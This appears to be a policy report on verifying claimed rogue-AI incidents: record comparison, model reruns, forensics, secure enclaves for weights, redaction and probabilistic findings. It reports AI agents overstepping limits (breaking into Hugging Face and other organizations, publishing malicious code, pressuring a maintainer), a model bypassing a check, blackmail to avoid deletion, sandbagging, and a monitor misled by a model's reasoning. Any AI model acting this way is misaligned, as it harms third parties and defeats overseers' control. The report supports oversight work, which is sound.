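A fabricated event is hard to sustain when several organizations hold records that could contradict it. In the billing example, a cloud firm may know which rented machines were running, and a network operator may know when and how much data passed between the AI company and the electricity supplier, even if encryption hides the contents. Cloud firms are not always as independent as they look, because some have invested heavily in the developers that rent their chips.

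Hugging Face reconstructed a good deal of the agents' activity from outside OpenAI. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's summary, which says it recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from July 9 to 13. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from a machine at a third company that the agents were using as a base. It then matched those actions with its own platform's logs.

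Even with more than 17,000 logged events, Hugging Face could not tell which model was responsible until it exchanged information with OpenAI. It also concluded that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found a different main motive in the agents' written reasoning. A victim's records can be good evidence of what agents did, but they are much weaker evidence of why they acted.

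Comparing records can also produce a conflict that nobody can resolve. In an example from Zhao, a mail server shows four emails from an agent's account, while the agent's signed log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao recommends calling such a conflict undecidable and naming the record that would have settled it. If the developer has lost that record, the auditor should report the loss as a separate failing rather than treat it as proof of misconduct.

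Investigators will probably need AI to compare records on this scale, but safety filters on commercial models may block their requests. This happened to Hugging Face because its logs contained real attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Wijk and colleagues ran into similar filters until OpenAI switched them off. A verifier should have a capable model installed and tested on its own hardware before an emergency begins.

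## Testing whether the model could and would have done it

In the billing example, good records would show which commands reached the electricity supplier and which agent sent them, but might not show why. Some records will also be missing or disputed. A verifier can learn more by testing the model itself. It needs to find out whether the model could have done what the claimant describes, and whether it would have done so unprompted or only because of something in its situation.

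An intrusion that nobody intended is a rogue-AI event whether the model misunderstood its task or knowingly ignored its limits. The two cases call for different responses because a clearer instruction may fix a misunderstanding, while a model that knowingly ignores its limits could do so again for any customer.

### Comparing the event with published results

Investigators can check a model's ability quickly by breaking the claimed event into steps and looking for test results on each one. The agents in the billing example would have needed to get into the supplier's network, obtain a password that allowed deletions, find the customer database and work through the night without help. Results come from independent evaluators such as METR, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model.

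METR measures agents by how long their tasks would take a skilled person. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of METR's report of the same name, puts this at two days or more for leading companies' agents in early 2026, about the most METR's tests could measure. A night of unaided work is therefore plausible.

A past incident can be better evidence than a benchmark score. During a hacking test that was accidentally connected to the internet, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model registered an email account, published malicious software and used a leaked credential to enter a security firm's database. A verifier should therefore not dismiss a claim that a model of similar strength broke into a billing system.

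A match between the model's abilities and those the incident required shows only that the claim is possible. If a dozen models and thousands of people could have carried out an intrusion, this model's ability to do it adds very little evidence that it did.

### Why a failed test does not show inability

Tests can rarely establish what a model cannot do, which limits what investigators can learn from a mismatch. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities because it did not have enough hard tasks. When it assessed the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. In a disputed case, the developer would have an interest in such scores looking low.

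Testers may also not try hard enough. A model can fail because it lacked a tool or ran out of time, and a determined attacker would give it the tool and more time.

Some models underperform on purpose. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, describes a test in which the model DeepSeek R1 read documents about what would happen if it scored too well. It often took them as an instruction to do badly. The cause was harmless, but the score would still have misled anyone trying to measure the model's abilities.

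Investigators can also test the wrong version of a model. Anthropic found that the safeguards on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the Mythos 5 intrusion almost at once, so a verifier that tested only a safeguarded model might wrongly conclude that the attack was impossible. Developers also have models with no public results. On September 23, METR (2026) recorded its view that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above an earlier Anthropic model, but that assessment became public only on November 9.

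A test of one agent is weak evidence of what hundreds can do together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared their discoveries on a message board, so no single agent had to find every step.

### Separating misalignment from mistakes

Model forensics is the study of why a model acted as it did. The Alignment Forum post classifies a harmful action as misalignment if the model knowingly violated the user's intent, and as a mistake if the model did not realize it was causing harm. Investigators read the model's written reasoning for possible explanations. Then they change one feature of the situation, rerun the model many times, and check whether its behavior changes as each explanation predicts.

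*Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the post, tests this in six settings where models misbehave. In one, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to a software library and save its work. The library was already full of errors, so the new check blocked the save. In 13% of runs, Kimi bypassed the check, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors.

Kimi's reasoning included remarks that fixing everything would be a lot of work. If laziness was the cause, fewer errors should have led to fewer workarounds, and they did. If Kimi had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised against fixing the errors when the researchers described the situation as somebody else's, but it never did.

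The researchers then let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A model that was hiding its cheating should have tended to choose a narrow review after cheating, but Kimi did not. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had found no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they warned that Kimi might have recognized the test or misunderstood the choice.

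A single sentence in the instructions can explain much of a model's behavior. The post cites an experiment by Hopman and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion and could blackmail someone to prevent it. The prompt told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When the researchers removed that instruction, the blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. *Propensity Inference* (2026) found more generally that threats to a model and conflicts between its goals and its situation increase unsanctioned behavior. In the billing example, investigators should check the agents' instructions for such threats and conflicts before deciding that the model is dangerous.

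The post lists ten cases in which alarming behavior turned out to have a benign explanation. The list is a useful warning against assuming guilt, but the cases were chosen to make that point, so a verifier can't use them to estimate how often the benign explanation is right.

### Anthropic's break-ins

Anthropic made the opposite error. On July 30, 2026, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude apparently attacked real targets because it took them for part of the simulation.

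In September, Anthropic withdrew that reading in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which also disclosed a fourth break-in. It conceded that it had been too confident about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was the model's own statements. The table shows what happened in each incident and what Anthropic learned from rerunning the models from partway through the transcripts.

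| Model | What it did | Result of the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software repository, and entered a security firm's database | Stronger hints that the internet was real had no clear effect on its actions. A plain statement that the host was live stopped that route to publication. |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organization's system, then stopped when it recognized a real company | It stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. |
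| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and deleted a user's account | Proof that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was forbidden cut the rate of contact from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried and failed to abandon its broken task, then entered a third party's machine; it tried to give up eight times in all | None: Anthropic made only a preliminary assessment. |

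Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the transcript separately, and they classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5's output had clearly identified about 1% as such. The model could evidently recognize the signs, but it interpreted them differently once it had a plan to pursue.

In another experiment, Anthropic reran the episode from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the internet might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11% without the added evidence. It still went outside its permitted environment about 45% of the time, as before.

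Reminders of the rules worked only briefly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when a message limiting the task to named targets came immediately before its next step, and in 40% when the message came three steps earlier.

Anthropic judged the models' conduct misaligned because the models interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing and took harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide anything. METR (2026) helps separate these findings by grading incidents on one scale for how far an agent knowingly exceeded its limits and another for how much it tried to avoid detection.

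It is less clear whether Mythos 5 meets the Alignment Forum post's definition of misalignment, which requires the model to have known what it was doing. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading, and its tools for inspecting the model's internal calculations gave only weak hints of unspoken doubt. A verifier would do better to report the experiments than to argue about the label, because "it kept going when the evidence showed that the target was real" is more useful to a government than "misaligned".

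The internal research model probably would not have broken in if it had been allowed to quit. It looked for other targets after the test environment automatically shut down the one it was supposed to attack. When Anthropic reran it from that point with permission to end a broken task without penalty, it quit every time within four steps.

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is based only on Anthropic's risk report and is separate from this investigation.

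### Reruns by a government institute

UK AISI also had an incident. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes its finding that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 of 122 test attempts between July 25 and 28. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs. This time the institute had allowed internet access deliberately, as it normally did for such tests, rather than by mistake.

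In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to press that person to accept it. The attack failed. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the moment before the model submitted the code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add facts showing that the project's owner was real and had nothing to do with the test.

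After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when the investigators let it continue the task, it kept attacking in every run, even after 16 edits. They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but it is unlikely to be negligible.

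A verifier that only asks a model what it would do could therefore get a reassuring but wrong answer. Five of the other six models in this experiment also frequently attacked after acknowledging, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models on them to see how common the behavior was. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. A verifier can compare a suspect model's rate with these, but they apply only to hacking exercises. Even in those exercises, a low rate can reflect difficulty, since Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, when it made no attempt.

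This work shows that a public body can run model forensics itself if it has the transcripts and access to the models. UK AISI was also investigating its own accident, and it acknowledged that its test design was partly responsible. It said it intended to have METR review the incident independently.

### What reruns can miss

A model doesn't always act the same way twice in the same situation, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun list as a basic limit on reconstructing incidents. Rerunning a test therefore estimates how often the model does something, and a low rate can mislead investigators when a company runs many agents. Suppose each agent in the billing test had a one-in-1,000 chance of deleting the accounts unprompted. If investigators rerun the test 50 times, they have a 95% chance of seeing no deletions, and may then suspect that a person ordered the original one. But if the company ran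 1,000 agents that night, and each behaved independently, the chance that at least one would delete the accounts unprompted was 63%.

Most reruns also take place in a simulation, to avoid repeating a real attack. Another AI model usually invents the replies from websites and servers. If the suspect model says during a rerun that nothing around it is real, it is correct, so its behavior is weaker evidence of what it would do online. In 89% of its runs in the UK exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated that the replies were fabricated, so the investigators left it out of their replay of the original incident.

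Recognizing a safety test can also make a model behave better. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

The result also depends on the exact version tested. Anthropic built a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, including a message board with notes from other agents. It tested eight production models, and none of them attacked. Anthropic had also trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in its tasks, and that version attacked in 38% of runs. A verifier that tested only the standard Opus 4.8 would have cleared the model, and might have missed a modified copy that was responsible.

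### The access METR wants

METR's proposal of July 2026 asks for much more than transcripts. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants outside investigators to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations;
- see complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident;
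- interview staff;
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count similar incidents during training.

For deeper inquiries, METR suggests retraining a model without parts of its training data to see whether the behavior disappears. It estimates a full investigation could take weeks or months, but thinks narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner.

OpenAI's agreement with METR the next day gave investigators transcripts and interviews but neither the main model nor the training data. Anthropic's own inquiry suggests how much the training data can matter. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on tasks that rewarded accepting failure instead of forcing a way past an obstacle. It released the other version, partly because staff found it more usable. Anthropic now calls removing those tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behavior,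 although it could not identify a single root cause. An outsider with only the finished model could have measured the behavior but would not have learned that the tasks had been removed.

### What a verifier could do in a day

The schedule for a claimed emergency leaves about a day for testing the model. Investigators can compare the claim with published results in a few hours. They can also ask the developer which version was running, what safeguards were in place, and whether the developer has unpublished test results.

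If the developer has kept the transcript and a runnable copy of the model, investigators can then attempt a small replay. Anthropic's incident runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so there is no time to repeat a whole run. Investigators should start just before the harmful act and sample only the next few steps. In the billing example, they might do this 50 times with the original text and 50 times with each of three changes: removing any instruction that could have encouraged the deletion, adding a reminder of which systems were in bounds, and stating plainly that the customers were real. If deletions almost stop when one instruction is removed, investigators should find out who wrote it.

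They will need AI to grade the results, and should have it read each run both with and without the suspect model's reasoning. When one of Anthropic's monitors could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led the monitor to conclude that nothing was wrong. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

A day is too short to establish a model's motive. Anthropic took about six weeks to abandon its first explanation, and Järviniemi and colleagues published their explanation on October 23, about twelve weeks after the UK incident. Officials don't need to know the motive to disconnect agents that are still deleting accounts, but they cannot use a rate from 50 reruns at one moment in one transcript to predict how other copies of the model would behave in ordinary work.

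## Protecting model weights and trade secrets during an investigation

To rerun a suspect model, investigators need some form of access to its weights, and to explain its behavior they may need to know how it was trained. Developers guard their weights and training methods closely, and not only out of self-interest. If a verifier cannot keep these secrets safe, every developer has a good argument for refusing it access.

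### What a leak would cost

A stolen copy of a model runs without the developer's filters or monitoring, and nobody can recall it. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use the case in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* to illustrate accidental exposure, one of seven security risks they see in outside access. Another is that a rival could learn enough about a model's training to build a similar one without stealing any weights. Google supported the study, and developers have an interest in stressing such risks, though the LLaMA leak did happen.

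A suspect model can also do harm while investigators run it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that two outside testing partners had seen its models act beyond the intended boundaries of a test. An investigator trying to reproduce an attack may have to switch off the same safeguards the developer did, so the model needs to run on machines with no route to the internet.

A permanent verifier would hold secrets from several developers, so a thief could get them all by breaking into one organization. METR already faces a smaller version of this problem. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, and only the researchers evaluating it can see its outputs.

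METR (2026) later disclosed two security incidents. Its account sorts companies' data into four tiers:

1. published results;
2. unpublished results from public models, and the keys for using those models;
3. output from private models, hidden reasoning, and keys to private models or models without safeguards;
4. trade secrets, such as training processes, release dates and internal incidents.

In March 2026, a METR researcher with no access to the two most sensitive tiers was running agents on a personal cloud machine. A flaw in the researcher's app silently disabled its login check. An attacker got an agent to reveal METR's key for public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often involve heavy use and because the developer had donated the credits, so there was no bill to limit.

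In May, hackers who may have wanted access to advanced models probed METR's public systems. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public transcript viewer. The database should have held only data from the two less sensitive tiers, but it also held some output from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes that the attackers never discovered it and that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident.

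METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones. None of its four tiers mentions weights. If a verifier made similar mistakes with a developer's weights, the loss could be permanent and far greater than $600,000, so the verifier should hold as little as it can.

### Four ways to give access

Investigators can work on the developer's premises, as Wijk and colleagues did at OpenAI. The developer gives them accounts on its own machines, where they search the records and run their tests, and they leave with notes. The weights never leave the developer's machines, but because the developer controls those machines, it could supply the wrong model or watch what the investigators search for.

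With a controlled interface, the investigators send text from their own offices to a model on the developer's servers. The developer already serves customers this way, so it could probably open an account for the investigators within hours. It can also show them the model's raw reasoning or measurements of its internal calculations. But the developer could read every test and send the questions to a different version of the model.

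If the developer transfers the weights, the verifier installs them on its own computers and can run or alter the model without the developer watching. The verifier needs suitable chips, the developer's software, and engineers who can get an unfamiliar model working. Developers rarely agree to transfer weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had received an unencrypted copy of a leading model's weights just so that it could keep its test questions secret (*Double Blind Evals*, 2026).

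A secure enclave, or sealed computing environment, offers some of the benefits of a transfer without giving the verifier a copy. The developer and the verifier each send encrypted material to a machine that neither can look inside. The machine runs the tests and releases only the results both sides have agreed to share.

The starting times in the table are rough estimates.

| Arrangement | What investigators can check | Start | Who could cheat | Cost of a breach |
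|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's premises | Records, staff accounts and, if the developer allows it, the model | Hours | The developer | Leaked notes, but no weights |
| Controlled interface | The model's behavior and any internal measurements the developer provides | Hours to a day | The developer | A thief with the key can use the model until somebody cancels it |
| Sealed environment | The model's behavior, and its internals if the software supports this | A day with preparation, weeks without | Whoever has physical control of the machine | Possibly both sides' secrets |
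| Transfer of weights | Behavior, internals and the effect of changing the weights | Days | The developer, by sending the wrong file; the verifier's staff, by copying it | Permanent loss of control over the model |

### How a sealed environment works

A sealed environment depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into each chip. The chip uses them to produce a private key for signing messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When the environment starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the machine's memory, so the company that owns the machine can read only the encrypted data.

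The developer and the verifier use remote attestation to check what the machine will do with their secrets, because encryption alone does not show this. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes that layer's hash, and the chip signs the full list. Both sides check the signature and compare the hashes with those of software they have already examined. They also send a random number that the signed reply must include, so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one. If everything matches, they send in their material.

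Both sides must also approve the code that will run inside, since a test program could be written to copy the weights out. Some of that code may be secret. Trask and colleagues describe a tool that lets a company black out lines of its code and then confirms that the hidden lines use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

In the billing example, the verifier has little reason to hide its replays, because they come from the AI company's own transcripts. It has more reason to hide new tests, because a company that knew them in advance could adjust its model to pass.

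### Matching the model to the incident

The signed list can include a hash of the weights to identify the model. To connect the model with an incident, the verifier also needs a hash recorded before the incident. A developer could publish a hash for every model it runs, even those it does not plan to release, because a hash reveals nothing useful about the weights.

Suppose the AI company published a fingerprint of its model's weights a week before its overnight test. If the fingerprint matches the weights the company later gives the verifier, then the verifier has the model the company said it would test, but the company could still have run a different model that night.

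*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) proposes closing this gap by running the model in a sealed environment during ordinary use. The chip would sign a statement linking each reply to its prompt and to the fingerprint of the weights. The paper suggests that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court to show which model was driving. In the billing example, a signed statement for the command that deleted the accounts would be strong evidence of which model issued it, but the company would have had to set up this system before the test.

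The fingerprint should cover more than the weights, because filters and standing instructions also affect what a model does. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a commercial Microsoft service whose published attestation policy lists the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions.

Compressing a model or changing its file format changes its fingerprint (hash), so a mismatch between fingerprints does not prove deception. Schnabl and colleagues propose that developers compress the model inside a sealed environment, which could sign a statement linking the old fingerprint to the new one.

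### Trials since 2024

Early trials put no real secrets at risk. In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried a sealed environment with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic, using GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of test data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the exercise took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the material and running the test took 71 seconds of that.

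Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, so a 500-token reply would have taken about four and a half minutes. An unsealed AI chip produced 202 tokens a second. They also had to compress the model and limit how much text it could read at once. This reduced version scored 51.4% on a standard knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version. A verifier that tested a copy like this could underestimate the original model's capabilities.

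Newer AI chips have sealing built in, and Trask and colleagues put the loss of speed below 5%. Sealing causes a larger slowdown when investigators inspect a model's internal calculations. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters. Sealing made the inspection take about a third longer, which an investigation could easily tolerate. The sealed environment was a product of McCann-Sayles and Verma's own company.

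*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a trial with Google DeepMind, the first in which both sides had real secrets to protect. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Neither could see the model's weights, and Google could not see their questions.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the trial. Outsiders could not inspect all of the software because removing all of Google's proprietary code from it would have taken too much engineering, and AVERI accepted this. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. The model ran on a single AI chip, while the largest models need many. Legal agreements and code review, rather than computing, were the main bottleneck.

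A replay of an incident would be harder to seal than a list of questions, because the agent's tools and simulated websites would have to be sealed too. Both sides would also have to review the code for all of them.

*Auditor in a box* suggests putting an open-weight model inside a sealed environment to check a company's practices for an outside auditor. A verifier could use the same method to search transcripts without seeing the secrets in them. But the AI assistants that read OpenAI's transcripts were often unreliable, and in a fully sealed system investigators would be unable to check an assistant's claims against the transcripts.

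### Flaws and physical attacks

A tampered-with machine can still produce an attestation that passes every check. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's audit of a sealed system that Meta built to process WhatsApp messages. The auditors found 28 problems, eight of them severe. For example, the system loaded some settings after computing its hashes. An insider could have used those settings to run malicious code, and users' phones would still have accepted the attestation. Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 problems and partly fixed four, and the eight it left were minor. Finding such flaws takes a careful review, so a verifier should commission one before it needs the system.

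Physical access to the machine is a more serious threat. In October 2025, university researchers disclosed an attack called TEE.fail, in which an attacker places a device between a computer's processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reported that the attack can extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems and undermines the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips. Unmitigated Risk puts the cost of the device at about $1,000. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its protections do not cover physical attacks of this type.

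An attacker with a stolen signing key could make an ordinary computer pass for a sealed one. A developer could use this to read the verifier's tests, and a verifier could use it to obtain the weights. In the August trial, Google owned the model and ran the data center. Nothing suggests that it interfered, but a verifier investigating Google would want the machine somewhere else, perhaps in a room that both sides guard.

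If a government has to decide within three days, the investigators should probably start on the developer's premises and record the fingerprint of the weights when they arrive. They could use a sealed environment that week only if the developer had already signed the legal agreements and both sides had already approved the software.

### Rules for redaction

A published report can also reveal secrets, and developers sometimes have good reason to want passages removed. Anthropic withheld some specific weaknesses from the public version of its August 2026 risk report to keep them out of search engines and AI training data. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this a reasonable decision but a notable gap in transparency.

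Sometimes the trade secret is also the most important finding. Suppose the investigators in the billing example discover that the company's training had rewarded the model for clearing out databases quickly. That detail is confidential, but it may also explain why the accounts disappeared. If the company had the right to remove any non-public information, as OpenAI largely did, it could cut that detail from the report.

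The simplest safeguard is a redaction statement like the one in the report by Wijk and colleagues, which says whether the missing material affects the conclusions. It takes minutes to write, but readers have to trust the investigators, who may want to stay on good terms with the company. METR shared even a post about its own security with several AI companies before publication, and made minor wording changes in response. A better statement would mark each redaction, explain it, and name whoever requested it. But officials who read "training method, one sentence removed" would not learn that the company's training may have caused the deletion.

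An outside reviewer, perhaps a retired judge with a technical adviser, could deal with that problem by reading the full text and requiring the company to explain what harm each disputed passage would cause. In the billing example, the reviewer might allow the report to state that training had rewarded similar deletions, but not to explain how. Two more people would then know the secrets, but the added risk seems small if they read the text in the verifier's offices.

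Time limits on objections and redactions would help. In an emergency, the company might get 12 hours to object, after which the verifier would publish everything except the disputed passages. Redactions could expire after a year or two unless the reviewer renewed them, for instance because a security flaw still hadn't been fixed. Expiry would come too late to inform the emergency decision, but it would give investigators a reason to write an honest redaction statement, since they would know that the public would eventually read the full text. If the verifier published a hash of the full report on the first day, anyone could later confirm that nobody had rewritten it.

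The company should have no right to remove the verifier's answer on any of the six propositions, the verifier's confidence in that answer, or the list of records the verifier requested but did not receive. The verifier can state all of these without describing the weights or the training. If agents are still exploiting an unrepaired flaw, the verifier may have to leave the flaw's location out of the report, but it can still warn that the danger continues.

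## Stating provisional findings during a fast-moving emergency

In a fast-moving emergency, the verifier will have to give its first answers on the six propositions before it has seen most of the evidence. If the government plans to decide on Thursday and the verifier has published nothing, ministers will rely on what the claimant or the developer has told them. The verifier should therefore publish provisional findings, which are dated statements of what the evidence supports so far, and expect to revise them.

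The verifier does not have to settle the whole claim before stating provisional findings. When Wijk and colleagues wrote on August 1 that they could not draw confident conclusions, OpenAI had already admitted responsibility, so nobody seriously doubted that the event had happened or whose agents had caused it. The investigators were unsure whether they had seen enough of the agents' activity to explain it.

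### What early statements get wrong

On July 16, Hugging Face correctly blamed autonomous AI agents for the intrusion but guessed wrong about their source. It thought the attacker had used either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model without safeguards. Most of the agents were running an unreleased model in its developer's own test. A government that acted on the guess might have restricted open-weight models, which were not behind the attack.

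The early statements also understated the scale. In late July, Hugging Face still described the intruder as "the agent", in a summary that Schneier quotes. A month later, Wijk and colleagues counted about 700 agents. The list of victims also grew when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed four other public services, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*.

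The first account of the motive, that the agents wanted the test's solutions, was only partly right. Wijk and colleagues had AI assistants classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the attack's peak hour. The assistants judged that about 60% mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked and roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

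Even the August reports were incomplete. On September 25, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* used only public evidence to describe many previously unknown behaviors. For example, the agents had ignored a warning from Hugging Face and searched its internal Slack messages for information about their test.

One incident can't establish a rule, but other victims will probably make similar mistakes, because they too will have to infer who is attacking, why, and how many attackers there are.

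### Likelihood and confidence

A provisional finding needs separate measures of likelihood, which is the probability that the claim is true, and confidence, which is the quality of the evidence behind that probability.

Suppose the verifier in the billing example estimates a 60% chance that no person directed the agents. On Monday, when investigators have only the electricity supplier's logs, this estimate is little better than a guess, and a single transcript could move it to 5% or 95%. If it is still 60% a month later because investigators have read everything and the decisive record no longer exists, further work will probably not change it. An official who can safely wait a day therefore has a good reason to wait on Monday but not a month later, even though the estimate is the same.

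American intelligence agencies take their standard vocabulary for likelihood from *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) usually known as ICD 203. Analysts may use either set of terms in the table, but the directive discourages mixing them.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
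| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Readers often understand words for probability differently from the people who write them. In 1951, American analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. The United Nations climate panel uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but the range that best fits how ordinary Americans understand the phrase starts at 65% or 75%, depending on the measurement method.

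Printing the numeric range beside a probability phrase helps readers interpret it as intended. In an experiment with ICD 203's terms, readers' interpretations matched the official ranges only 32% of the time on average when they saw the words alone, and 66% when the text gave the range in brackets after the phrase. There was no substantial improvement when readers had to click on a table or hover over the words to see the ranges.

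An international verifier would have a further reason to use numbers, since a probability of 85% is "very likely" under ICD 203 but only "likely" under NATO's 2016 standard. Words could also mislead ministers, who might take "very unlikely" as a reason to do nothing, although it covers probabilities up to 20%. A probability just over 10% may be enough to justify switching off one model for two days.

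Confidence is harder to standardize. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. The National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper from 2019, found that analysts confuse them too. Agencies had never agreed on what "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence required, and most products seemed to default to "moderate". The two measures are also related. According to the paper, it is nonsensical to say that one country will almost certainly invade another and then express low confidence in that judgment, because nobody can be almost certain on poor evidence.

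A verifier could avoid some of this confusion by defining confidence as how far the missing evidence could plausibly move the probability. "High" might mean a change of no more than 10 percentage points, "moderate" 10 to 30, and "low" more than 30. Investigators would still need judgment to choose a level, but outsiders could later check whether the probabilities in high-confidence findings had stayed within 10 points of the original estimates.

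### Updating on new evidence

The standard way to revise a probability is Bayes' rule. Investigators convert the probability to odds, multiply the odds by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, and convert the result back to a probability. The figures in the next example are illustrative.

Suppose 10% of claims that a developer's agents attacked someone are true, so the odds that such a claim is true are 1 to 9. Investigators then find that the times of the intruder's commands in the victim's log match the hours of the developer's test. They would expect this match in 80% of true cases and 10% of false ones, so it is eight times as likely if the claim is true. Multiplying the odds by eight gives 8 to 9, which is a probability of 8/17, or about 47%.

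A network operator then reports that its own records show traffic between the two companies that night. If this report is five times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 40 to 9, and the probability rises to 40/49, or about 82%.

This second step is valid only if the operator's finding is independent of the first. Suppose the second report instead comes from a consultant who has read the victim's log and confirms that the hours match. The consultant would see the same entries whether the log was genuine or forged, so this report adds almost nothing and the probability stays at about 47%. An official who counted it as separate evidence would wrongly raise the probability to 82%.

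American officials made this kind of mistake before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Their claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories appeared in many intelligence reports, but it came mainly from one informant, who later admitted he had made it up.

OpenAI and Hugging Face had separately found two of the same credentials and the same outside storage account before they compared records, so one faulty log could not have produced both matches.

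The result also depends heavily on the starting probability, which nobody knows well. The same two independent findings raise a starting probability of 1% to only 29%, but raise one of 30% to 94%. The verifier should publish its starting probability and its multipliers so that critics can substitute their own.

### Reports at 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days

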